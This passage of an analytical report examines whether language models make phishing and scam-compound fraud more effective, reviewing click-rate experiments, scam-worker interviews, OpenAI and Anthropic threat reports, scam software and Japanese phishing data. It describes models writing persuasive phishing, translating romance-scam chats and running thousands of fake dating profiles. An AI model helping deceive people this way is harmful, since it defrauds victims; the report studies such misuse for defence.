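| Low | 3.3% (3 of 91) | 7.6% (7 of 92) | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) |
| Medium | 6.1% (6 of 98) | 7.2% (6 of 83) | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) |
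| High | 5.3% (5 of 94) | 5.6% (5 of 89) | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) |
| All with information | 4.9% (14 of 283) | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) |
| None found | 4.0% (65 of 1,635) | 3.2% (47 of 1,471) | – |

Among people with public information, the model's spear phishing got about 1.5 times as many clicks as its generic email and 2.1 times as many as the human-written generic email. The ratio is 1.8 when the two generic emails are pooled. The paper's figure is 2.74, which matches the click rate for all spear phishing, including the researcher's handwritten emails, divided by the rate for all generic phishing.

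Even the lower ratios are uncertain, since only 18 people in this group clicked on the model's generic email. The model's spear phishing did better than that email by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 6.8, so personal detail seems to help, but the effect could be small. It made almost no difference for people with the most public information. Czybik and colleagues suggest that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and drifted off the subject, leaving fewer concrete details in the email.

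The comparison between the generic emails also changes in the table. The model's email did worse among people without public information and 1.9 points better among people with it. Chance could easily explain either difference, so these results don't indicate that readers preferred the model's prose.

The handwritten spear phishing is more informative, because the researcher used the same facts and invented senders as the models and got more than twice as many clicks. With only 99 recipients, the true rate could be from about 16% to 33%, but even the bottom of that range is well above the models' 10.4%. Bad grammar in the models' emails probably doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers had picked the email-writing model in a blind comparison that scored plausibility and tone. More likely, the researcher was better at judging what a particular person would want to open.

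The 100 emails that relied on this judgement took an expert 11 hours and 40 minutes, or about half an hour per click. The models' emails cost about three cents each in searches and computing, or roughly 30 cents per click. The models' advantage over the human here was lower cost, as the cheap-labour answer predicts.

### A model against a professional writer

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) controlled the topic better. They tested 9,129 employees of a large US university with lateral phishing, which comes from inside an organisation, typically from an account the attacker has taken over. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote emails on the same three topics from identical instructions. The emails offered a job, offered glasses for a coming solar eclipse, or posed as a message from the recipient's supervisor about professional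 development.

| Topic | Clicks, human-written | Clicks, model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's request | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Eclipse glasses | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| Job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| All three | 10.9% (508 of 4,652) | 12.2% (544 of 4,477) |

Over all three topics, the model's click rate was 1.2 percentage points higher than the human's, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to +2.5. All of this lead came from the eclipse email. On the other two topics, both writers got clicks from about 13% of recipients. The model's eclipse email beat the human's by more than chance would explain, but this compares only two emails, and the model's may simply have been a better email about eclipse glasses.

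The topic mattered far more than the writer. A request from a supervisor got more than four times as many clicks as a job offer from a stranger, whoever wrote it. Switching from the job offer to the supervisor's request would raise an attacker's click rate by about 17 percentage points, compared with about one point for replacing a good human writer with GPT-4.

The researchers also made small changes to the human's emails so that the sender, subject, urgency and degree of personalisation matched the model's. This makes the comparison a fairer test of prose, but it also puts some of the model's choices into the human's emails, which would tend to bring the results closer together.

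Other trials fit this pattern without adding much precision. The largest, *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025), had 36,699 participants. Czybik and colleagues report that its click rates exceeded 30% in places, particularly at smaller companies, and that model-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones. They also describe a master's thesis by Nathan Sniegowski, with 23,743 recipients, which found that model-written emails often seemed more credible because they were relevant to the reader as well as polished. Neither study separates the effect of polish from that of relevance. Bethany and colleagues summarise an older experiment in which human-written emails deceived more people than emails from GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4.

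### When the comparison is a real scam

Two smaller trials compared the model's messages with real scam emails, which should be easier to outperform than messages written by a communications professional. The differences are larger, as expected.

In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent emails about Starbucks to 112 people recruited at a university. The control group received an existing scam email aimed at Starbucks customers. The other groups received one written by GPT-4, one that followed the V-Triad, or one that combined the two. The V-Triad is a set of rules for making deceptive messages credible and relevant.

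| Email | Click rate, everyone | Click rate, active participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scam | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Human, using the V-Triad | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with the V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

Each email has two figures because many participants never answered the follow-up survey and may not have seen the email. The right-hand column leaves out participants who neither clicked nor answered the survey.

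GPT-4's email got more clicks than the scam (30% against 19%), but each group had only about 28 members, so the difference is about three people. The gap between GPT-4's email and the human-written one is much larger, and it counts against the idea that fluency is what matters. GPT-4 already wrote correct English in 2023, but its email didn't name the university, while the human-written one addressed students by name and carried a logo.

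The follow-up trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% for the control email, 54% for the human experts' email, 54% for emails that a model researched and wrote alone, and 56% for model-written emails that humans then checked. The difference between 12% and 54% does not measure the value of good writing.

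The control email began as real spam that invited academics to a research workshop and asked them to pay. When mail programs blocked early versions, the researchers reworded the text until every program accepted it. The experts' email offered a place on a research project with a well-known university, and the model's emails referred to each recipient's own work. The groups' emails therefore differed in what they offered as well as in how they were written, and the rewording had probably removed some of the control's crudest language.

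The reasons participants gave support this reading. About 40% of the people who received model-written emails said that the personal content made them trust the message, compared with about 20% for the experts' email and none in the control group. The model-written and expert-written emails scored equally well on presentation, which covered spelling, grammar and layout.

Yet the experts had sent everyone the same email, and it did as well as the individually researched ones. Everyone in the trial was a student or researcher, so one well-chosen offer could appeal to all of them. A bank's customers or a large company's staff would have less in common. The trial shows how much a suitable offer matters, but it is weaker evidence that each recipient needs a separate one.

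In both trials, the researchers also graded the model's emails by how much they would have wanted to change. In 2023, they thought that three quarters needed work on credibility or relevance, and none needed only small changes to the language. A year later, 71% needed no changes and another 25% needed only minor rewording. The researchers did the grading themselves, and the 2023 figures are all multiples of 25%, so they probably graded very few emails that year. Still, the grades suggest that the model improved at things other than grammar, which had little room for improvement. Newer models should likewise gain most from better choices about what to write and to whom.

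### The human writers could already write

Every detailed comparison between a model and a human used a capable human writer. At TU Braunschweig, the generic email came from a working template and the spear phishing from a senior researcher. Bethany and colleagues chose a communications professional to represent the upper end of human ability. When a model ties with such a writer, its prose is about as persuasive as good human prose, but the comparison doesn't measure how much an attacker gains by replacing bad prose.

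Whether this gap matters depends on the attacker. Someone who rents a phishing kit or copies a successful template already has competent text, so the trials use the right baseline for this case. The trials suggest that a model's version of the same generic message would bring in few extra clicks, if any. Much ordinary phishing probably relies on such kits and templates.

These experiments do not cover a non-native attacker who has no template for the situation, perhaps because the message has to answer a particular supplier's email. That attacker would previously have used machine translation. None of the experiments compared translated text with model-written text, and none asked people to write phishing emails in a language they knew poorly. The university trials used English or German, so they can't test the claim about Japanese.

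Comparing badly written human messages with a model's would not, on its own, show whether fluency makes more people fall for a message, because models change more than the language. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on model-written phishing, reports that such phishing often combines several kinds of persuasion, such as authority, scarcity and an appeal to consistency, while human-written phishing relies more heavily on a few. If more people fell for the model's messages, the cause might be the persuasion techniques rather than the fluency.

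Recent studies have mostly shifted from fluency to personal detail. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) compares model-written emails with four increasing amounts of information about the recipient's workplace. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and chose in a survey what they would do with them. The study can show which details make a message seem believable, but it didn't measure whether people actually clicked, and it included no badly written email for comparison.

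### What readers look for and what they do

Many people say they look for mistakes. In *Oh, sh*t! I actually opened the document!* (2024), a study of how people deal with suspicious emails in virtual-reality headsets, one participant called typos "a big red flag" and another did not think hackers have good grammar. In the survey behind *How Good Are We at Detecting a Phishing Attack?*, 23 participants believed that grammar, source and content were enough to identify a phishing email. Participants were also more certain that old phishing emails were attacks than that recent ones were, which would fit with better writing making phishing harder to detect. But recent phishing has also improved in other ways, such as by imitating real companies' designs better.

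These answers partly repeat what people have been taught, since security agencies have long told the public to watch for misspellings. Someone can remember that advice in an interview and still forget it when hurrying through a full inbox.

The sender matters more in studies that track where people look or ask about an email they have just dealt with. *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (Zhuo, Recomendable and colleagues, 2024) recorded people's eye movements as they worked through emails. Those who paid attention to the sender were less likely to fall for phishing, and first impressions depended on whether the email was relevant, familiar and visually convincing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, the sender was the most common reason for suspicion, and correcting an email's wording with a language model doesn't make a strange address look right.

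McAlaney and Hills (2020), in *Understanding Phishing Email Processing and Perceived Trustworthiness Through Eye Tracking*, came close to running the missing experiment. They showed 22 psychology students 32 emails for ten seconds each and asked how trustworthy each one seemed. The emails came in matched versions, with and without a particular warning sign. Emails with misspellings or threats were rated least trustworthy, although the students noticed threats and urgent language sooner than misspellings.

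This is evidence that people trust a message less when something in it is misspelled, but it is weak evidence about fluency because McAlaney and Hills describe the misspellings as being in the sender's address. A false address is itself a sign of fraud, and it would remain after a model had corrected the prose. The students were also asked to judge trustworthiness, which makes people look harder than they usually would, and they had nothing to click.

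Di Nocera, Arciulo and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from outside English in *The Geometry of Suspicion*. They asked 32 native Italian speakers to sort 106 emails into suspicious and harmless ones while a camera tracked their eyes. Each suspicious email contained one to eight warning signs, such as grammatical errors, a false domain or an odd request, so the results can't separate the effect of bad grammar from that of other signs. Their review of earlier studies also notes that people often look straight at a warning sign and still misjudge the email.

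The cleanest experiment on language errors, *If You’re House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email*, did not involve fraud. In it, 83 native English speakers read replies to an advertisement for a housemate and judged the writer. The same text appeared without errors, with typos, or with grammatical slips such as "your" for "you're". Readers' reactions depended on their personalities. Errors in phishing emails may likewise put off some recipients and not others, but judging a possible housemate is different from deciding whether an email is from your bank.

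In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), researchers sent phishing emails to people at a university and deliberately put spelling errors and other clues in every message. Many recipients clicked anyway. The researchers speculated that such clues were not decisive for many users, but admitted that they did not know how much the clues had affected anyone. They had no correct version for comparison, so the results don't show how many more people would have clicked without the errors.

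*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* includes an accidental comparison. In 11 of the 24 emails from its human experts, a formatting mistake turned a long block of text into a link. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who received the correct version. Only one person mentioned the mistake. The researchers wondered whether it had made the email seem more human, or whether the bigger link was easier to see. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, and a formatting mistake may not affect readers the way a grammatical one does. But the clicks do show that an email with an obvious flaw can still work if the offer is good.

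### How much errors would have to matter

Although nobody has measured the effect of errors on clicks directly, we can work out how large it would need to be. Let *s* be the share of people who would click on a correct message but whom the mistakes put off. Correcting the message then multiplies the number of clicks by

1 / (1 − *s*).

If mistakes put off one in ten of the people who would otherwise have clicked, correcting the mistakes brings 11% more clicks. If they put off half, clicks double. To match the 1.5-fold difference between the model's personal and generic emails at TU Braunschweig, mistakes would have to put off a third of these people, and to match the 2.1-fold difference from the human-written generic email, more than half.

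These people have to read closely enough to notice the mistake, take it as a warning, and overlook everything else that is wrong. Someone who skims will click on either version, and someone who checks the sender's address will reject both. A third seems high for ordinary phishing from an outside address, given how many people clicked on the error-filled emails in the 2018 study and how often readers mention the sender. This judgement rests on indirect evidence, and a good trial could overturn it.

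Some people do check a message for language errors and fall for it when they find none. Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 463 employees who had typed information into the fake page, and 34 replied. Before going ahead, some of them had looked for typos or strange symbols, as security training recommends, and the email passed because its prose was clean. They also rated the internal address as a strong reason for trusting the email, at 4.77 on a scale from 1 to 5. The emails did come from inside the university, so checking the address would not have protected them.

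This suggests that good wording helps most when the attacker has already removed the other warning signs. Perfect grammar removes only one of several reasons to doubt an email from an unknown address, but odd phrasing may be the only warning sign in an email from a colleague's hijacked account. The Russian-language forum member who advertised for native English speakers was in the second situation, since they already had access to companies' email.

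## What do scam operations use language models for?

Click rates are a poor measure of frauds that depend on weeks of conversation. The best evidence on these frauds comes from people who worked in scam compounds and from AI companies that banned the compounds' accounts. Both describe workers constantly using language models to translate and reword chat messages. Neither can say how much extra money this brings in, and the larger gains may come from uses that are still rare.

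### What the workers describe

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 were more senior people such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. Only the 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards cover AI. Those insiders used ChatGPT daily and described a standard routine. A worker pastes in a draft or a victim's message, asks for what they need, and copies the answer into the chat with the victim. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government.

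Workers routinely used ChatGPT to translate messages into languages such as Arabic, Cantonese and Portuguese. They also used it to polish the tone of their drafts and suggest replies. Translation and rewriting help with language, but suggested replies would also be useful to a worker who spoke the victim's language perfectly.

Gressel and colleagues call a practice routine if at least 75% of the 34 interviewees reported it and emerging if fewer than 35% did. They apply these labels to groups of practices, so their figures don't show whether translation was more common than drafting replies. The emerging group consists of automation pilots, including small trials in which one worker used a model to answer several victims at once. None of the interviewees described a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage.

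Some scam workers used ChatGPT for help that translation could not provide. Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) includes the account of Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in a compound on the border between Myanmar and Thailand. English is an official language in Kenya, but Okindo had to convince US estate agents that he was a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer. He said ChatGPT supplied the local expressions. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or the housing market in some American town, he pasted in the question and sent back the answer. His bosses provided a script for each day of the scam, so the model mostly supplied what the script did not cover. Reuters could not verify all of his story, though an anti-trafficking group confirmed he was among the Kenyans freed from compounds in 2025.

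A Burmese man who spoke to Reuters anonymously gave the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. He was working in a scam compound in 2022 when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he said it transformed his job. He could court dozens of people at once with its poems and flirtatious messages, and he thought the writing made victims trust him more. He is only one person recalling his own experience, but he credited ChatGPT with both better prose and more conversations.

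### What OpenAI found in the accounts it banned

OpenAI's investigators can read what scammers typed, so their cases show more directly what the scammers asked for. In February 2025 they described two networks, both apparently in Cambodia. The scammers in OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) mainly spoke Chinese and posed as young women. They approached men over 40, many in medical professions, often by replying to the men's posts about golf. They sometimes had ChatGPT write these public comments, but more often used it to translate private chats between Chinese and Japanese or English. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) covers a fraud that offers victims easy online work and then charges them a fee to withdraw their supposed earnings. Its operators mainly translated short comments between Urdu and English.

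*Operation "Wrong Number"* (OpenAI, 2025) describes another task scam, in which most of the requests to ChatGPT were again for translation. The scammers translated incoming messages into Chinese and their replies into the target's language, which could be English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda or Haitian Creole. A Chinese-speaking gang in Cambodia would struggle to hire people who write Kinyarwanda, but Google Translate has covered all six languages since 2020. The uplift in fluency is therefore only the difference between ChatGPT's translations and Google's, which may be large for Kinyarwanda and is probably small for Spanish.

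OpenAI believes the gang did not use its models to write the introductions that new recruits received after the first text message. These introductions were routine and would suit almost any conversation, so one stock version was enough. ChatGPT became useful when a target wrote something that needed its own answer.

In February 2026, OpenAI exposed a scam whose operators posed as lawyers who could recover money for fraud victims. OpenAI found that they most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for "American English" or the style of a lawyer. Machine translation could not easily have supplied that tone. The operators also used ChatGPT for a task other than translation, forging a New York bar membership card.

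OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that most of the scammers' interactions with ChatGPT were relatively simple tasks such as translation, and that every scam operation the company had banned in 2025 used AI mainly to work faster and on a larger scale. One Cambodian gang ran WhatsApp groups in which half a dozen accounts discussed their investments, posing as an expert and followers with varying degrees of confidence. The gang wrote the whole conversation in Chinese before using ChatGPT to translate it in a single block, which let them reuse the deception on Americans with little extra effort.

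None of this shows that good translation made the scams succeed, because the investigators had no similar gang without a model for comparison. In the romance-baiting case, OpenAI saw many false starts, including conversations where the target called the scammer out or asked to be left alone. Many targets of the Urdu–English scam were highly sceptical, and OpenAI judged that few were likely to have paid. A gang can still make money when most people refuse, and in both cases there were signs that some victims had paid.

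### Translation behind the scenes

Scam compounds also need translation among their own staff, because managers often speak Chinese while workers may come from Kenya, India, Indonesia or Myanmar. The romance scam whose chatbot posed as a receptionist targeted Indonesian men and employed workers who spoke Indonesian. OpenAI found that the scam's operators used ChatGPT both to write to victims and to translate between these workers and their Chinese-speaking supervisors. One user who gave his occupation as "scammer" also asked for tax advice.

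The network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. It ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. Its staff used ChatGPT to translate their messages to targets and to each other, as well as discussions of work permits and overstayed visas. They kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape.

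This is a real gain from removing a language barrier, and no phishing experiment could detect it. A gang that can give orders in any language can recruit or imprison people from more countries, and can pick those who already write the victims' language well. Its staff would be cheaper or more suitable, even if victims never read anything a model wrote. The size of the gain is hard to estimate because compounds managed multinational workforces before ChatGPT with interpreters and ordinary translation apps.

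### Software made for scammers

Some companies sell tools that avoid the slow work of copying and pasting. For *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), the US nonprofit C4ADS examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they had used. KT Smart Translation translates into more than 100 languages inside 14 messaging and social media platforms. It relies on four services powered by language models and includes a GPT-4 chatbot that can play a role using specialist knowledge of an industry. The other set, 007TG, shut down in December 2025. It offered automated replies, let one worker pass a victim to another, and used AI to analyse employees' behaviour for their bosses.

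C4ADS studied the tools' code and marketing, which show what functions the tools offered but not how often scammers used each one. Customers did pay for KT when free translation was available elsewhere, which is better evidence that they valued it than free use of ChatGPT would be. But they may have been paying as much for convenience as for better wording, since KT also kept all their accounts in one place.

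*How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (Associated Press, 2026) describes what such software let one worker do. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a Malayalam speaker from southern India whom traffickers took to Myanmar, posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He said he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, including a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a building painter in Germany.

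Nobody speaks enough languages to cover that range. But 50,000 people in a month is about 1,700 a day, so he could have exchanged only a few messages with most of them. His reach depended on both translation and software that let him manage dozens of profiles at once, and his records don't show how much each contributed. Blockchain analysts told the Associated Press that scammers who bought these tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. That figure is their total income, including whatever they would have stolen without the tools.

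Sellers sometimes advertise qualities other than fluency. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a Telegram bot that offered several AI models to romance scammers and had more than 10,000 users a month. Its operators promoted Anthropic's Claude as the "high EQ" (emotional intelligence) model. Anthropic concluded that the bot helped non-native speakers write persuasive messages without the usual linguistic warning signs. That is plausible, because the service appeared to be Chinese and supported scams in the United States, Japan and Korea. But the operators evidently expected their customers to care about charm, which many native speakers also need help with.

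### Why translation is easy to find

Because OpenAI sees only its own service, a gang that translates with Google and asks ChatGPT only for advice about advertising will look like one that doesn't need translation. A gang can just as easily look like it uses language models only for translation if it translates with ChatGPT but automates its conversations with a model on its own computers.

Translation also makes a fraud easier for the model's provider to recognise. A scammer who can't read the victim's replies has to paste them into the model, so the provider sees both sides of the conversation. In the "Wrong Number" case, OpenAI could read supposed employees' demands for refunds. A scammer who shares the victim's language might only ask for a friendlier version of one sentence, which looks like an ordinary request. Automatic filters are unlikely to catch what the provider misses, since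 those Gressel and colleagues tested identified none of their romance-baiting dialogues.

Uneven detection could heavily skew OpenAI's case counts. Suppose 100 gangs use ChatGPT to translate and another 100 use it only to improve messages in their own language. If OpenAI catches and bans 30% of the first group and 10% of the second, translators will make up 30 of its 40 cases, although they are only half of the gangs.

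Many investigations also begin with a tip. Meta alerted OpenAI to the Urdu–English scam, WhatsApp provided the lead for the Poipet network, and an independent researcher pointed Anthropic to the Telegram bot. Such tips are more likely to expose gangs that contact thousands of strangers than a careful fraudster with five victims. Counting requests is also misleading, because each translated message needs a new request, while someone can write a chatbot's instructions once and have it answer thousands of people.

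The selection of cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report favours automation, because the company says it chose the most notable and novel ones and that they "aren't typical misuse". Interviews, by contrast, probably understate automation. Gressel and colleagues found many of their interviewees through charities and survivor networks, which wouldn't lead them to gangs that use software in place of captive workers.

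Language help is very probably the most common use of language models in scam compounds whose workers write to foreigners, since interviews, chat records and commercial software all point to it. How common it is among fraudsters in general is much less certain.

### A model against people with good English

Gressel and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring a gain. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for a study of how people form relationships online. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes each per day over seven days. One partner was a person and the other an AI agent, but participants believed both were people. The partners followed a plan that was based on real scam playbooks but left out romance, and on the last day each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

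The agent persuaded 46% of the 22 participants who finished, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also scored the agent higher on trust. They sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and some described it as a good listener.

The advantage can't have come from overcoming a language barrier. Everyone wrote in English, the human partners came from the lead author's university, and nothing suggests that their English held them back. The researchers even added small typos and loosened the punctuation in the agent's messages to make them look like casual texting. The agent seems to have won people over by being attentive. It kept asking questions and got in touch when a conversation had gone quiet.

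The size of the advantage is very uncertain, since the percentages correspond to only ten people and four people. How easily chance could explain the gap depends on how many participants installed both apps, which the paper does not report. Between equally persuasive partners, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The paper's much stronger statistical result (p = 0.007) is for trust scores, not installations.

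The two requests also differed. The agent recommended a productivity app, having mentioned two days earlier that it was helping a friend improve one, while the human partners recommended a puzzle app under another pretext. Some participants may have preferred a productivity app. All of them knew their partners were part of a study, which probably made installing an app feel safer than it would with a stranger. After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but some participants may have had suspicions they never mentioned.

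The human partners were also much less experienced than real scammers. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, whereas compound workers may have months of practice and face beatings if they miss their targets. The result is decent evidence that a model can hold a friendly conversation at least as well as a beginner with good English, but it does not show that a model would outperform an experienced scammer, or that people who install a free app would also hand over their savings.

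### What a conversation costs

Gressel and colleagues report that 87% of scam labour consists of routine conversation. That figure comes from a single division in Myanmar, so it may not hold elsewhere. About 260 of the division's roughly 300 staff found victims and built trust, and about 40 did everything else, including management, money laundering and the final theft. If models can handle these conversations, compounds could in principle replace most of their staff. But insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model.

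The paper gives no sums, but one recruit's pay gives a rough idea of labour costs. A Pulitzer Center article describes Htun, a former English tutor who answered a job advertisement in Laukkai, Myanmar, in February 2022. The recruiter offered him about $715 a month because he had some English and computer skills, and he ended up running romance scams in English. This was nine months before ChatGPT was released, so gangs could already buy competent English cheaply.

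At $715 for a 30-day month, a worker costs about $24 a day. The cost per conversation depends on how many the worker handles.

| People chatted with per day | Wages per person per day | Over four days | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.38 | $9.53 | $71.50 |
| 30 | $0.79 | $3.18 | $23.83 |
| 100 | $0.24 | $0.95 | $7.15 |

Okindo's bosses demanded that he hold at least ten conversations at a time. Gressel and colleagues describe dozens as normal for human workers, and Koorimannil used AI software to handle more than 100. His supervisors gave him four days to make each victim fall in love. Figures based on wages are only rough, because they leave out food, guards, bribes and buildings, and a captive may receive far less than $715.

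They do suggest that compounds have little to gain from saving wages. Going from 30 conversations to 100 saves $2.23 per target over four days, and replacing the worker completely would save at most another 95 cents. Suppose one target in 1,000 loses $20,000, which makes the average target worth $20. The $2.23 saving then raises profit per target from $16.82 to $19.05, or 13%. But the worker also handles more than three times as many targets, so the profit from four days' work rises from about $505 to about $1,905, mostly because of the extra conversations.

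That gain depends on finding enough promising targets, and translation helps by opening up more countries. It also depends on the senior staff who handle the final stage. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that compounds always pass a trusting victim to these staff, who persuade the victim to invest. If the 260 people who chat produced three times as many trusting victims, these few specialists would have to handle three times as many too.

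Free accounts make full automation even less attractive. Okindo said that many of his fellow workers used the free version of ChatGPT. Their compound therefore got a model's help with every message for free and still had a person to notice mistakes. An automated system has to outperform a worker using a free model, which is harder than outperforming a worker without one. Police raids could make automation more attractive, because it does not require holding large numbers of captives in a building.

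Some scam operations have already automated much of the conversation. Messages from the operators of the partly automated Indonesian romance scam suggest they handled hundreds of targets at once and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

The scams section of Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a larger operation. A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States and advertised the people on them as real. Claude operated about three quarters of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these invented people sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio hired real people to make live video calls and provide other proof that the app was genuine. It paid them per message and call, and another AI model suggested their replies.

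A person who sends one message a minute for 12 hours a day would send about 10,000 in two weeks. The studio would have needed roughly 230 such people to match Claude's output, almost as many as did the chatting in the Myanmar division. The studio is the clearest case of a model replacing labour, but its business was unusually easy to automate. Users paid for the conversation itself, so the studio didn't need a skilled person to take over and steer them into a fake investment. It also paid its human workers by the task, so it had more to gain from replacing them than a compound that holds its workers captive would.

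Claude gave the studio both fluent English and labour, and a Chinese company may have needed both. But without Claude, an American company with the same apps would also have had to find some 230 people to write the messages, and probably pay them more.

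## Has fraud grown where language used to protect people?

If fluency is the main gain, fraud from abroad should have grown most in countries whose languages few foreign criminals could write, and mainly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Japan is the most commonly cited example. Proofpoint counted a record 770 million scam emails worldwide in May 2025, and The Star reported that 81.4% of those analysed targeted Japanese speakers.

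Japan did not necessarily receive four-fifths of the world's scam email, because Proofpoint had sender data for only 240 million of the emails. About 195 million of those targeted Japanese speakers. Their share of the total could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the other 530 million did, to 94%, if all of them did. Even 25% would be extraordinary for a country with less than 2% of the world's population. But one month's count can't show when Japan became such a popular target, or why.

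### The rise began before ChatGPT

The Council of Anti-Phishing Japan, an industry body, has collected phishing reports since 2005. Kato (2026), who chairs its steering committee, presented the yearly totals alongside losses from two crimes that phishing contributes to.

| Year | Phishing reports | Change | Online-banking theft | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55,787 | – | ¥2.5bn | ¥27.4bn |
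| 2020 | 224,676 | +303% | ¥1.1bn | ¥25.3bn |
| 2021 | 526,504 | +134% | ¥0.8bn | ¥33.0bn |
| 2022 | 968,832 | +84% | ¥1.5bn | ¥43.7bn |
| 2023 | 1,196,390 | +23% | ¥8.7bn | ¥54.1bn |
| 2024 | 1,718,036 | +44% | ¥8.7bn | ¥55.5bn |
| 2025 | 2,454,297 | +43% | ¥10.4bn | ¥51.1bn |

Reports grew 17-fold between 2019 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. In 2023, the first full year with ChatGPT, they grew by 23%, the slowest rate in the table. The early growth looks larger in percentage terms because the numbers started so low, and the largest absolute increases came in 2024 and 2025. Proofpoint's email counts also began to climb sharply before ChatGPT, around nine months earlier in February 2022, and then jumped from at most 200 million a month to more than 500 million in 2025.

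The later growth came mostly after mid-2024. The National Police Agency gave a total of 633,089 reports for the first half of 2024, only 6% above the average half-year in 2023. That leaves about 1,085,000 for the second half. Phishing therefore grew slowly for a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, then jumped by 71% in six months. A delayed effect of language models is possible, since criminals may have needed time to adopt them and the models' Japanese was improving. But other things changed in 2024 too. Kato notes that from about May, phishers increasingly forged the addresses of unrelated companies, mainly those whose email settings did not tell mail services to block forgeries. New phishing kits made for Japan went on sale a few months later.

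There is some evidence that language did protect Japan before. In *The Japanese Financial Services Attack Landscape* (2023), the security company Rapid7 found that English had been the most common language since 2021 in phishing for the customer data of Japanese financial firms, and took this as a sign of the language barrier. But it also found that attackers often reach Japanese companies through their foreign subsidiaries, where an English email would be normal. The barrier clearly did not stop phishing aimed at the public, since the council had already received more than half a million reports of it in 2021.

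Proofpoint's own research likewise casts doubt on the company's public statements that Japan's language barrier has only recently fallen. Its *CoGUI Phish Kit Targets Japan with Millions of Messages* notes that high-volume phishing of Japan is not new and that the company described similar campaigns in Japanese in 2020.

### Ready-made Japanese

Much of the recent phishing used a kit called CoGUI. Customers sent 172 million messages with it in January 2025, and SC Media's *Extensive credential theft conducted by new CoGUI phishing kit* reports more than 580 million from January to April. The emails mostly imitated Amazon, along with payment apps, banks, brokers and the tax agency. Proofpoint believes several separate groups of Chinese speakers used the kit. Even their campaigns in other countries mainly targeted Japanese speakers and organisations with staff in Japan.

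According to *Beyond CoGUI*, by Liu, Song and colleagues, the kit's developer began selling it on Telegram in September 2024 under the name FishingMaster. About 500 installations were running at once by January 2025, and the kit eventually imitated more than 70 Japanese brands. Early advertisements invoked Japan's wartime crimes in China and presented fraud against today's Japanese as revenge. Revenge is a reason to target Japan that is unrelated to language, although sellers may use patriotic slogans mainly to attract customers.

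As with 16Shop, the kit's customers did not need to know their victims' language. Neither Proofpoint nor Liu and colleagues establish whether its author used a language model to write the Japanese. If so, it probably saved little money. If a native speaker had charged $100 per brand, an invented price, the text for 70 brands would have cost $7,000, or about a thousandth of a cent for each of the 580 million emails. Kato shows that mass phishers also reuse the same message and change only the company's name.

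Google Threat Intelligence Group's *2 PhaaS 2 Furious* (2026), a survey of a dozen Chinese-language phishing services, makes a stronger case for fluency. Older kits often came with poorly translated templates, whereas these services sell what Google calls "cultural fluency at scale". One, YY Lai Yu, covers 119 countries but focuses most on Japan, and has offered more than 400 templates since November 2025. Some warn that loyalty points are about to expire, a familiar worry for Japanese shoppers, and others refer to a winter subsidy for electricity bills. Such details require local knowledge as well as correct grammar, and machine translation never supplied that knowledge.

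Google also found that several services use AI, but its example is a tool that copies a real company's website from its address, so the company itself wrote the Japanese on the fake page. A language model is still an obvious source for the text of the email. A criminal who reads Japanese news could also have thought to use the electricity subsidy without a model, and Liu and colleagues describe CoGUI's author following Japanese news to keep the templates up to date.

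The scale of the phishing also depended on particular people. Emails plunged during the Lunar New Year holiday in early 2025, which suggests that the senders took time off. In May, CoGUI's author panicked over published research about the kit and shut the service down. Liu and colleagues found about 1,150 phishing domains using the kit in April but only about 60 in June, including those on a relaunched version. By November the relaunched version had about 560. Language models were available throughout, so their absence can't explain the fall.

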